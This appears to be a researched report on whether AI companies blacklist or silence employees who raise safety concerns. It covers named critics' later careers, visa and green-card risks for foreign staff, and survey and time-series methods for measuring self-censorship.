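### What happened to 13 critics

One way to look for blacklisting is to choose a group of critics by a fixed rule and see where they went. Picking people from memory would favor those with memorable careers. The table below includes the seven people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by name in June 2024. It also includes named people whose dismissal by a frontier AI company, after a dispute involving safety, became public between 2024 and early December 2026. This group may be incomplete, because many dismissals never reach the press. The table leaves out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose disputes with Google came earlier.

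"Unconfirmed" means only that the answer isn't established. The person may well have found a job quickly.

| Person | Employer and date of leaving | Resigned or dismissed | Next job | Time to next job | Frontier AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI, 2023 | Resigned | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Unconfirmed | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Resigned | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | Under a year | No |
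| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind, before June 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Neel Nanda | Still at Google DeepMind when he signed | Neither | Kept his job | None needed | Yes |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Resigned | METR | Unconfirmed | No |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI, before June 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI, about 2021 | Unconfirmed | Redwood Research | Unconfirmed | No |
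| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Dismissed | Founded an investment firm | About two months | No |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, early 2026 | Dismissed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Devin Kim | xAI, by June 2026 | Dismissed, by his account | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
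| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Dismissed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of the 13 is confirmed to have moved to a different frontier company after speaking out. I wouldn't conclude much from this about critics' prospects, because so many entries are unconfirmed. The three people OpenAI dismissed in October had also had only about two months to find work, and a senior researcher's job search can easily take longer.

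Some signatories had also taken their next jobs before they signed the letter, so those jobs don't show whether signing hurt their prospects. Ziegler left OpenAI about three years before he signed. He had spent three years there, then spent two at Redwood Research before joining METR, according to METR's page *Daniel Ziegler*. Hilton had also moved to his nonprofit before signing. Their later job searches, if they made any, would be more informative.

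Both Ziegler and Saunders have since left METR. Saunders writes in his Alignment Forum profile that he resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. METR's page *William Saunders* lists him as former technical staff but doesn't name his next employer. The page *Daniel M. Ziegler* on dblp, a publication database, lists a 2025 paper that Ziegler wrote with Leike and many others. So at least one signatory was still working with a frontier company's researchers the year after the letter. Outsiders often coauthor papers with company staff, though, so the paper doesn't show that Anthropic employed him.

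Nanda's case is better evidence that employees can speak out with little harm to their careers. He signed the letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he was still there in 2025. But the letter addressed AI companies in general and made no specific accusation against Google, so his managers had less reason to resent it than OpenAI's managers did.

The table excludes Leike because he resigned without signing the letter, but he joined another frontier company within the same month. OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who is also not in the table, along with Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking, and he later worked at Anthropic. He isn't known to have criticized OpenAI, but his career suggests that an accusation of leaking doesn't by itself keep someone out of the industry, which is mildly encouraging for Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

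### Why careers are hard to interpret

Some critics didn't want another job at a frontier company. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful, and he would probably have had similar doubts about its competitors. A person who thinks the whole industry is reckless may choose to work at a nonprofit, and her career would then look the same as that of someone every company had rejected.

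Some critics didn't need another job. Aschenbrenner's investment firm was managing more than $1 billion by 2025. Even employees in ordinary jobs at frontier companies may own enough shares to take a year off, so a long gap between jobs could mean either that nobody would hire them or that they chose not to work. Noncompete terms, which California bans but Britain allows, can also delay a move for reasons unrelated to criticism.

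Fame may help or hurt a critic who is looking for another job. When Leike joined Anthropic, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. Anthropic gained the leader of a research program and some good publicity about its commitment to safety. A junior engineer who had made the same complaints would bring neither. But if she complained only to her manager, other companies may not have heard about it, while anyone can look up the names on an open letter.

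Critics who leave for nonprofits or their own companies may be the most employable. Those who are still looking for work, or have taken jobs in other industries, are less likely to have public profiles, so a list of known careers could make the outcomes look better than they were.

A rejected applicant who suspects blacklisting may also keep quiet, because complaining about one company could discourage the next from hiring them. The table relies on job histories and news reports rather than interviews, so it doesn't show whether any of the 13 lost an offer.

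Direct testimony would therefore be valuable, but some kinds would be much more convincing than others. Frontier companies reject most applicants, so even a well-qualified critic's rejection is weak evidence that her criticism was the reason. A withdrawn offer is stronger evidence, because the company had already decided that she was good enough. It would be stronger still if she could produce the written offer and show when the company learned about her criticism and that it withdrew the offer soon afterwards. The best witness might be a recruiter or hiring manager who received a warning about her and was willing to say who gave it.

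### How much a clean record would prove

If a researcher interviewed 10 critics who had all looked for jobs at frontier companies and found that blacklisting had shut out none of them, that would not show that blacklisting almost never happens.

But if the true rate were 20%, there would still be about an 11% chance of finding no cases among 10 people (0.8¹⁰). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the rate *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

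(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

Solving this gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Even if none of the 10 had been shut out, the true rate could still be as high as about one in four.

The bound falls slowly as the group grows:

| Critics followed, none of them shut out | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single case is also weak evidence of how common blacklisting is. If one of the 10 had been shut out, the upper bound would rise to about 39%, but a true rate below 1% would still be just about possible. A newspaper story about one blacklisted researcher would show that blacklisting can happen, but not whether it happens to one critic in three or one in a hundred.

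These figures are valid only if the critics are a random sample and their outcomes are independent, and neither is likely. Most of the known critics came from OpenAI and knew each other. If one company decided to hire or avoid them as a group, 10 people would provide little more information than one or two. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the table suggests, and larger still for the 13 people above, because it isn't known which of them applied for a frontier job after speaking out.

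### A better test

A better study would compare critics with similar people who left quietly. For each critic, a researcher could find two or three colleagues who left the same company in the same year without criticizing it publicly, and who had similar seniority, specialties and publications. She would ask everyone whether they wanted another job at a frontier AI company, how many they applied for, how far they got and how long it took. If critics who wanted such jobs got them much less often than quiet colleagues who also wanted them, a general shortage of jobs would not explain the difference.

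Leike and Andrea Vallone are one such pair. Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, apparently without criticizing OpenAI in public. Leike made the same move after criticizing OpenAI loudly, but both were senior, and many companies would have wanted them.

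Finding enough pairs would be difficult. Suppose 60% of the quiet leavers who want a frontier job get one within a year. A study with around 20 people in each group would usually detect a drop to 10% among critics, but it would need nearly 100 in each group to detect a drop to 40% just as reliably, and that would still be a serious penalty. There probably aren't that many publicly known critics who want to go back. Including people who raised concerns only inside their companies would help, but the researcher would have to find them, and they would have to trust her with their names.

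The matching would also be imperfect. Critics may be more confident than their colleagues or less willing to compromise in an interview, and either trait could affect their chances of being hired, whatever employers thought of their criticism. People who believe they were blacklisted may also be more willing to take part. The researcher could reduce this self-selection by choosing names from staff lists or published papers before contacting anyone.

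Economists often study hiring discrimination by sending employers made-up résumés that differ in one detail. This probably wouldn't work for frontier research jobs, because interviewers would expect to have heard of a serious candidate or to know someone who had. A researcher could instead show hiring managers descriptions of openly fictional candidates, some of whom had signed a critical letter, and ask which they would interview. Managers might hide a bias they knew looked bad, so each manager should see only one version of a given candidate.

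The companies could run the most informative test themselves, because their recruiting systems already record who applied, who got an interview and at what stage each application ended. An independent auditor could identify the applicants who had publicly criticized an AI company, compare their progress with that of similar applicants who had not, and read any notes from back-channel reference calls.

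## Employees whose right to stay depends on their employer

A foreign employee on a work visa who loses her job after criticizing her employer may have to leave the United States before she finds another, whereas a citizen can live on savings while she looks. Her visa ties her right to live in the country to a job with one employer, and her family's right to live there usually depends on hers. Daniel Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit after leaving OpenAI, but someone on a work visa would have had about two months to set it up and have it sponsor her. She therefore risks more by speaking out than a citizen with the same pay and shares.

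### How many people this could affect

No frontier AI company publishes how many of its employees hold work visas. The best figures on AI researchers come from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced the backgrounds of researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 63% had earned their first degree abroad, including 38% in China.

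Figures for particular companies are much patchier. In July 2025 Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, posted details of a list of 44 people on Meta's new superintelligence team. He said the list came from an anonymous employee. About three-quarters of the people on it were first-generation immigrants.

Both figures probably overstate how many researchers depend on a visa, because many immigrants are permanent residents or citizens. They also provide little information about junior engineers, who have had less time to become permanent residents.

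### What happens when the job ends

The H-1B and the O-1 are the visas that matter most here. The H-1B is for jobs that require a specialized degree, and companies must enter a lottery for a limited number each year. The O-1 is for people with "extraordinary ability", such as well-published researchers, and has no annual limit. Both depend on a petition that an employer normally files for particular work.

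Since January 2017, a regulation has let an employee who resigns or is dismissed stay for up to 60 days, or until her authorized stay expires if that is sooner. She can use this grace period once for each approved petition, and it doesn't give her permission to work (Shen 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an employers' lobby).

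USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) lists four steps that can let a worker stay longer after her job ends, if taken in time. A new employer can file a petition for her, or she can apply for a different status, permanent residence, or a work permit based on "compelling circumstances". USCIS, the federal immigration agency, has since archived the page as out of date, but the regulation on the 60-day grace period still stands.

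An H-1B holder can start a new job as soon as the new employer files its petition, and someone who has already been through the lottery generally doesn't have to enter again. An O-1 holder must wait for approval, although the new employer can pay for a decision within 15 working days. The O-1 is therefore slightly worse for someone who has just lost their job, even though it goes to more prominent people.

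The government can also shorten or refuse the grace period. *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen, reports that officials rarely did so until recently but that refusals are becoming more common. Officials decide whether the period applies when they consider the worker's next application, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. An employee deciding whether to speak out therefore can't be certain of getting the 60 days.

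Workers on H-1B and some other visas may soon lose the 60-day grace period they can receive after losing a job. On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing it, which would make some workers immediately removable when they lost their jobs, according to de Guzman's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (2026). Public comments closed on 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). The proposal has no legal effect until DHS issues a final rule, but it could make employees more cautious before then.

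### An example: a job that ends on 1 October 2026

Suppose an engineer on an H-1B visa warns her managers about a safety test and the company dismisses her. Her last paid day is 1 October 2026. The 60-day grace period normally starts the day after the last paid day, so hers ends on 30 November.

| Date | Day of grace period | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | None | Her last paid day |
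| 2 October | 1 | The grace period starts |
| About 16 November | 46 | She needs an offer by roughly now, because the new employer needs about two weeks for paperwork |
| 30 November | 60 | A new employer has filed for her, she has applied for another status, or she has left |

In practice, she has about six and a half weeks to find a job, and interviews at a large company can take most of that. If she fails, she could apply to stay as a visitor, which might give her more time but wouldn't let her work. If her authorized stay ended on 31 October, she would have only until then.

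The company has some control over the deadline. If it gave her paid notice until 31 October, she would normally have until 30 December. It could offer this out of kindness, or in return for her signing a settlement that limits what she says. Under the DHS proposal, she would have to leave as soon as the job ended unless she had another right to stay.

### Which stages of a green card application survive

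Many visa holders are also waiting for a green card, which gives permanent residence and frees them from needing a sponsor. In the usual process, the employer first shows that it couldn't find a qualified American for the job, then files an immigrant petition. The employee applies for permanent residence once a place is available. What she loses by changing jobs depends on how far she has got:

| Stage when she leaves | What happens to it |
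|---|---|
| Labor certification, the test of the American job market | A new employer has to start again |
| Immigrant petition approved | A new employer usually repeats both steps, but she generally keeps her place in the queue |
| Application for permanent residence pending for under 180 days | It may fail if the original job is gone |
| Application pending for 180 days or more | It can continue if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation |
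| Petition she filed for herself | It survives, because it doesn't depend on an employer |

An approved immigrant petition can also let an H-1B holder stay beyond the normal six-year limit. An employee in her sixth year without an approved petition has much more to fear from dismissal than a colleague who has one.

Country of birth also affects how long an employee waits for a green card, because the law limits how many go to people born in any one country each year. An Indian-born engineer in one of the main employment categories can wait more than a decade, while a German-born colleague usually waits far less. Strong researchers can sometimes avoid most of this by petitioning for themselves as people of extraordinary ability.

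### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. In most cases, this wouldn't stop an H-1B employee dismissed after speaking out from finding another sponsor. Harvard International Office's *Additional Updates on the Presidential Proclamation Affecting H-1B Visas* (2025) explains that government guidance exempted extensions, amendments and changes of status granted to people already in the country. The fee mainly applied to people abroad who had no valid H-1B visa.

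The engineer in the example would normally be exempt from the $100,000 fee if a new employer filed for her by 30 November. If it filed late and officials decided she had lost her status, the fee could apply. A frontier AI company might pay it without much trouble, but it is a lot for a small nonprofit that wants to hire a safety researcher.

The government can't currently collect the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump has since extended the policy to 21 September 2027, but the court order still blocks collection (Brown Immigration Law, 2025, *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation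 Through 2027*, updated after the extension).

DHS intends to resume collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee if it wins in court, according to Foster's *$100,000 H-1B Payment Requirement Currently Not Being Collected*. Another federal court has found that the president had the power to impose the fee, according to the law firm Littler. DHS has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for petitions that count toward the annual limit. This fee would not apply to changes of employer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), so it would mostly affect people getting their first H-1B, including new graduates.

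### The British rule

Foreign staff at Google DeepMind in London may face a similar deadline. When a sponsored worker's job ends, the employer has to tell the Home Office, which normally cuts the time left on her visa to 60 days. The 60 days start from the Home Office's decision, which can come weeks after her last day at work, so she often has longer than she would in California. Leading researchers can instead get a Global Talent visa, which doesn't tie them to an employer.

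### Studies of visa holders

Economists have done much more research on whether visas stop people from changing jobs than on whether they stop people from complaining. *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a large US government survey of college graduates and found that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. However, job changes jumped when people received permanent residence, which suggested that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about 20%, for example from 10% of them changing jobs in a given year to 8%.

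In *Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers* (2017), Depew, Norlander and Sørensen also found that many employees whom six large Indian technology firms had brought to the United States left for other firms. The number who left varied with the state of the economy. These workers were clearly not trapped, though a visa holder who wants to leave may find it much harder in a recession.

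Pay offers indirect evidence of employers' power over people waiting for green cards. *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow, 2012) compared immigrants' earnings before and after they became permanent residents with the earnings of similar people. It estimated that employer-sponsored immigrants gained about $11,860 a year from the green card, so many of them had probably been accepting less than they could have earned elsewhere.

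These results could easily understate the effect on speaking out. A visa holder who changes jobs voluntarily can find a new sponsor before she resigns and needn't use the grace period, but one who is dismissed after complaining has to start looking when the grace period is already running. She might therefore be willing to move to a rival but very reluctant to criticize her manager.

The closest evidence on complaints comes from a different group of workers. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, a program that used local arrests to find people to deport and that started at different times in different counties. After it started, safety regulators received substantially fewer complaints from workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries at those workplaces rose. This suggests that fear of deportation can keep people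 from reporting real dangers. But many of those affected were low-paid and some had no legal status, so the effect wouldn't be the same size for an engineer with a valid visa and a lawyer.

None of these four studies focused on AI staff. A useful survey of AI employees would ask about immigration status and compare visa holders with permanent residents of similar seniority and nationality. Comparing visa holders with citizens would be less informative, because people who grew up in different countries may differ in how willing they are to criticize a boss.

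### Why AI specialists may have less to fear

Well-known AI researchers are probably among the easiest people to sponsor for a visa. Companies that offer pay packages worth millions of dollars can easily afford the legal fees, and several can start the paperwork within days. Jan Leike, who is German, left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, well within 60 days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also German, criticized OpenAI's security under his own name, as have some other foreign nationals who signed open letters.

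Neither man's immigration status is public, which weakens these cases as evidence. Foreign nationals with green cards can speak more freely, so those who speak publicly may mostly be people who no longer need a sponsor. A junior engineer with few publications would also struggle to get an O-1 visa or to petition for herself, and her next employer might take longer to decide.

Some companies can also let a valued employee who loses the right to stay work from abroad. In 2025 the US government refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and she planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver. An employee dismissed for a "breach of trust" can't expect the same help.

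### Protection for visa holders who report violations

Federal immigration law forbids employers to retaliate against H-1B workers who report violations of the program's conditions, such as being paid less than the company promised. If a worker can show that her employer punished her for such a report, USCIS may excuse a gap in her status. But the rule doesn't cover warnings about dangerous AI models or workers on O-1 visas.

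California's whistleblower laws protect foreign employees as well as citizens, and state law treats a threat to report a worker to the immigration authorities as retaliation. But a worker who wins under these laws gets money or an order against the employer, not a right to remain in the country. A case can take years. A judge can order temporary relief sooner, but the engineer in the example would need it before 30 November, probably while she was also interviewing for jobs.

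A visa holder who is dismissed after making a complaint could continue her lawsuit from abroad. An employer that wanted its foreign staff to feel safer could promise 60 days of paid notice to any visa holder it dismisses in these circumstances. That would usually double the time she had to find a new sponsor, and the company would not have to decide who was right about the complaint.

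## How self-censorship can be measured

Self-censorship is harder to count than dismissals because an employee who decides not to send an email leaves no record of that decision. Researchers could ask employees about it, but someone too frightened to write to her manager may be just as wary of a questionnaire.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that fear distorts a survey answer only when four conditions hold. The respondent must have someone in mind, such as her employer, think they could learn her answer, believe she knows which answer they want, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An AI employee filling in a company survey on a company laptop could easily meet all four. If a university ran the survey, she might believe her employer couldn't learn her answer, but only if she trusted the university.

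### Separating fear from other reasons for silence

A survey that asks only whether people stayed quiet will overstate self-censorship, because people have many reasons for saying nothing. Suppose 500 employees answer a survey. Of these, 300 had no safety concern in the past year, 110 had one and raised it, and 90 had one and kept quiet. The 90 give these reasons:

| Main reason for keeping quiet | People | What it is |
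|---|---|---|
| It didn't matter much to them | 25 | Indifference |
| They came to accept the company's decision | 20 | Agreement with the employer |
| The details could help an attacker or expose a colleague's private life | 15 | Legitimate discretion |
| They thought nobody would act on it | 10 | Futility |
| They feared the consequences | 20 | Self-censorship |

The same 20 people make up 22% of those who kept quiet, 10% of those who had a concern, and 4% of everyone. A campaigner and a company could therefore quote accurate figures that seem to contradict each other.

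People may also misreport their reasons for staying silent, because it is more comfortable to decide that a concern was minor than to admit to being afraid. Researchers can ask an employee whether she would have raised the concern if she had been certain that nobody would hold it against her. They can also ask whether she told her manager. If she didn't, and he already had access to the same confidential details, secrecy can't explain why she kept the concern from him.

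### Direct anonymous questions

The simplest method is to ask people directly whether they have censored themselves and promise not to record their names. If 400 people answer honestly and 40% say yes, the margin of error is only about five percentage points.

Employees may not trust a survey's promise of anonymity, because a form that asks for team, seniority and immigration status can identify someone in a group of 30 even without a name. Those who respond may also self-censor more or less often than those who don't. If 300 of 1,000 employees respond and 20% of them report self-censorship, but the true rate among the other 700 is 50%, the rate for the whole company is 41%, about twice what the survey found.

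Researchers rarely know the true answer to a sensitive question, so they can't easily tell how much people conceal. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, found an exception in a 2011 Mississippi referendum on whether to declare that life begins at conception. They asked voters how they had voted and compared the answers with the official count in 19 counties. In most of these counties, direct questions understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points.

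That is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers picked counties where they expected a lot of concealment. When Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with a more protective method across 264 experiments, the bias was typically below 10 points, and in some subject areas it was about zero. But those experiments covered topics such as prejudice, voting and drug use, where an honest answer seldom puts someone's job at risk.

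### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. The researcher randomly divides employees into two groups. The control group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I have changed teams this year" and "I cycle to work". The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "In the past year I kept back a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Everyone in both groups reports only how many of the statements are true of them, without saying which.

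Suppose the control group reports an average of 2.1 items, and the group whose list also includes the sensitive item reports 2.5. Random assignment makes the groups similar on the ordinary items, so the extra 0.4 should come from the sensitive one. An estimated 40% of employees have therefore censored themselves.

With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 item, the margin of error is:

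1.96 × √(1²/200 + 1²/200) ≈ 0.20

The true share could plausibly be from 20% to 60%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many respondents, or about 1,600, which is more people than most AI companies have on their safety staff. Even if the 400 respondents were a company's entire research division, the margin would still be about 19 points, because most of the noise comes from the random assignment of respondents to lists.

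Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment is about 14 times as variable as a direct question asked of the same number of people. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment is more accurate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 percentage points. By their formula, the threshold is roughly nine points for 400 respondents. A list experiment inside one AI company would therefore be worthwhile only if employees concealed a lot when asked directly.

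Comparing groups is harder still. Even with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points, so it couldn't show, for example, that visa holders censor themselves somewhat more than citizens.

Researchers can reduce the noise. In a double list experiment, everyone sees two lists, and the sensitive item appears on only one of them. This roughly halves the variance, which would cut the example's margin to about 14 points. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes also asking the question directly. Researchers can then count the people who openly admit to self-censorship and use the list only to estimate how many of the others are hiding it.

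This protection fails when an employee answers "five", because that reveals that all five statements apply to her, including the sensitive one. Designers can avoid most such cases by choosing ordinary items that seldom apply to the same person. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) also describes replacing the ordinary items with a count that has no upper limit, such as how many flights someone took last year.

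*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a double list experiment in which only about 1% of the people who saw the sensitive item gave a total that revealed their answer to it. The researchers also tested whether adding that item changed how people counted the others, and found no evidence that it did. But a frightened employee can hide her answer in any list experiment by leaving the sensitive item out of her count.

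### Randomized response

Randomized response adds noise to each answer. The employee privately rolls a die. If it lands on 1 or 2, she says "yes" whatever the truth, and otherwise she answers honestly. Nobody who sees her "yes" can tell whether she was admitting something or the die roll required it.

The researcher can still work out the overall rate. If 60% of people say "yes", about 33 points come from the die and the other 27 from the two-thirds who answered honestly, so the true rate is 27/67, or about 40%. With 400 people, the margin of error is about seven points, much smaller than the list experiment's 20.

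The evidence on whether randomized response makes people answer more honestly is mixed. In Mississippi, its estimates were much closer to the official count than those from direct questions. But in *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann tested three versions on about 6,000 people who had played online dice games for a $2 prize, some of whom had cheated. None of the versions beat a direct question. One did get more cheaters to confess, but it also led some people who hadn't cheated to say they had, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions. Researchers who compared only the totals might have counted those false confessions as a success.

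In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments and found that innocent people said "no" even when the die told them to say "yes", because they worried that a "yes" would look like an admission. This can make the estimated rate negative. If only 30% of people say "yes" when the die alone should have produced 33%, the formula gives a true rate of −5%.

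A computer can add the noise instead, so the respondent doesn't have to say anything false. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, did this in phone surveys of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They told some workers that the system would automatically record a random share of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a leaked complaint couldn't be sure the worker had made it.

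When the researchers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by a supervisor and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. When they automatically added false complaints to the answers, these rates rose by 290% and 271%, even after they subtracted the false complaints. Reports of threats rose by 45% from a starting rate of 9.9%. Not recording which team a worker belonged to made no significant difference. Deniability therefore seems to have mattered more to these workers than giving fewer identifying details.

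This is the most relevant of the survey experiments, because these workers had a real employer to fear. It measured harassment rather than silence about safety, though, and AI researchers may react differently. They would also have to trust that the software adds the noise, which an outside auditor could check. Boudreau and colleagues argue that list experiments and dice work poorly when used repeatedly within a company. Worried employees give the safe answer, and once enough of them do, those who answer "yes" are no longer well protected.

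### Vignettes that vary the risk

A vignette is a short fictional scenario. Each employee might read about a researcher who finds that her company skipped a test for a new model, then say how likely the researcher is to report it. Only half the copies mention that the company dismissed a colleague last month after he raised a similar concern. The copies are otherwise identical.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 400 people to read one of two versions of a story about a character who could report a problem, and only one version mentions a dismissal. Of the 200 who read the version without the dismissal, 62% expect her to report the problem, compared with 45% of the 200 who read the other version. The dismissal lowered the share by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Because the versions were assigned at random, differences in readers' personalities or concerns can't easily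 explain the gap. The researcher could also vary the audience or whether the character needs a visa.

Asking employees about a fictional person in a vignette is less threatening than asking them to admit that they have kept quiet themselves. But no one's income is at risk in a fictional scenario, and people may overestimate how brave they, or others like them, would be. Vignettes can show which risks matter most to employees, but not how many are currently keeping quiet.

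### Private views and public ones

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran developed the idea of preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It goes further than self-censorship, as when a researcher who opposes a launch tells the meeting she supports it.

Kuran argued that revolutions surprise almost everyone because people hide their views until enough others speak out. Suppose five researchers all think a launch is reckless. The first will object whatever the others do, the second will object if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. If the company had dismissed the first researcher a week earlier, the other four would have stayed silent, although none of them had changed their mind. A company where nobody objects may therefore still have many unhappy employees.

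A survey can measure self-censorship by asking all employees the same question but telling a randomly chosen half that their managers will see the answers with names attached. If 70% want a launch delayed when they answer privately and 45% do when they answer under their names, the loss of privacy accounts for the 25-point difference. What employees are told must be true, so the company would have to agree to this arrangement, and some staff might reasonably refuse to take part.

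Elections sometimes provide a similar comparison. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in a telephone poll the day before the Mississippi vote, 44% of likely voters said they planned to oppose the measure, while 57.6% voted against it in the secret ballot. The 11% who were undecided could explain much of that difference.

Fear of the employer doesn't explain all of the gap. An employee might reasonably be more tactful in public, or exaggerate when nobody can hold her to what she says. Social pressure can also make an employee sound more alarmed in public than she is, for example if her friends all worry about AI.

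### Before and after a shock: the Wikipedia study

Another approach is to observe how people's behavior changes after a frightening event. In June 2013, the press began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then became warier of reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He tracked 48 articles, on subjects such as car bombs and Al Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a government list of terrorism-related keywords and had 415 internet users rate how sensitive each one was.

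Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before the event and another after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the event. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the immediate jump or drop and β₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

The drop was about 995,000 monthly views, or over 30% of the total in May 2013. Views of the article on Hamas spiked enormously during two wars in Gaza, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, and Penney subtracted that decline, leaving a drop of about 10 percentage points.

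*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the care in Penney's study but noted that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the decline in readership.

The sharpest criticism came in a lawsuit against the NSA, in which the organization that runs Wikipedia relied on an updated version of the study. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, made several objections:

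- Thirty-five of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, so their decline began before the revelations.
- Interest in terrorism surged in April 2013 because of the Boston Marathon bombing and then faded. When he moved the break in the model to April or May, it still found a statistically significant change.
- People read these articles less in summer, and the period after the revelations included six summer months out of 15, against three out of 17 before.
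- Penney's comparison articles, on subjects such as infrastructure and government agencies, had followed different trends even before June 2013.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that articles are too noisy to judge individually and that most studies of this kind combine their data. He also showed that views of the 23 most sensitive articles followed the predicted pattern, rising until June 2013, dropping significantly, and then declining.

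Penney is right that the month of an article's peak proves little. An article could peak in 2012 because of a news story and still lose a quarter of its remaining readers in June 2013. But Salzberg's point about the timing is serious, because if the model also finds a break in April, it can't separate fear of surveillance from fading interest in the bombing. The study is consistent with a chilling effect, but it doesn't establish that there was one or how large it was. Salzberg wrote in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that he objected to Penney's model and data, not to interrupted time series in general.

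### A study of a firing's effect on colleagues

A similar study could test whether OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 silenced their colleagues. It would need more than one outcome, because each has innocent explanations:

| Outcome | Who has the data | What fear might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reports | The company | Fewer reports, or more of them anonymous | Fewer problems to report |
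| Public posts about safety by named staff | Anyone | Fewer or blander posts | New rules on social media |
| Contacts with outside evaluators | The company and the evaluators | Fewer messages, and more of them copied to lawyers | An investigation ended, or contacts moved to a formal channel |

A rise in the share of internal reports made anonymously would be particularly informative about self-censorship, because staff who had found fewer problems would have no obvious reason to start hiding their names.

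The study would also need a comparison company, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to account for changes across the industry. Suppose staff at the company that dismissed people filed 120 internal safety reports in the six months before the dismissals and 84 in the six months after, a fall of 30%. Over the same period, reports at the comparison company fell by 10%, from 100 to 90. A 10% fall at the first company would have left 108 reports. It had 84, so the dismissals may have cut reporting by about 22%.

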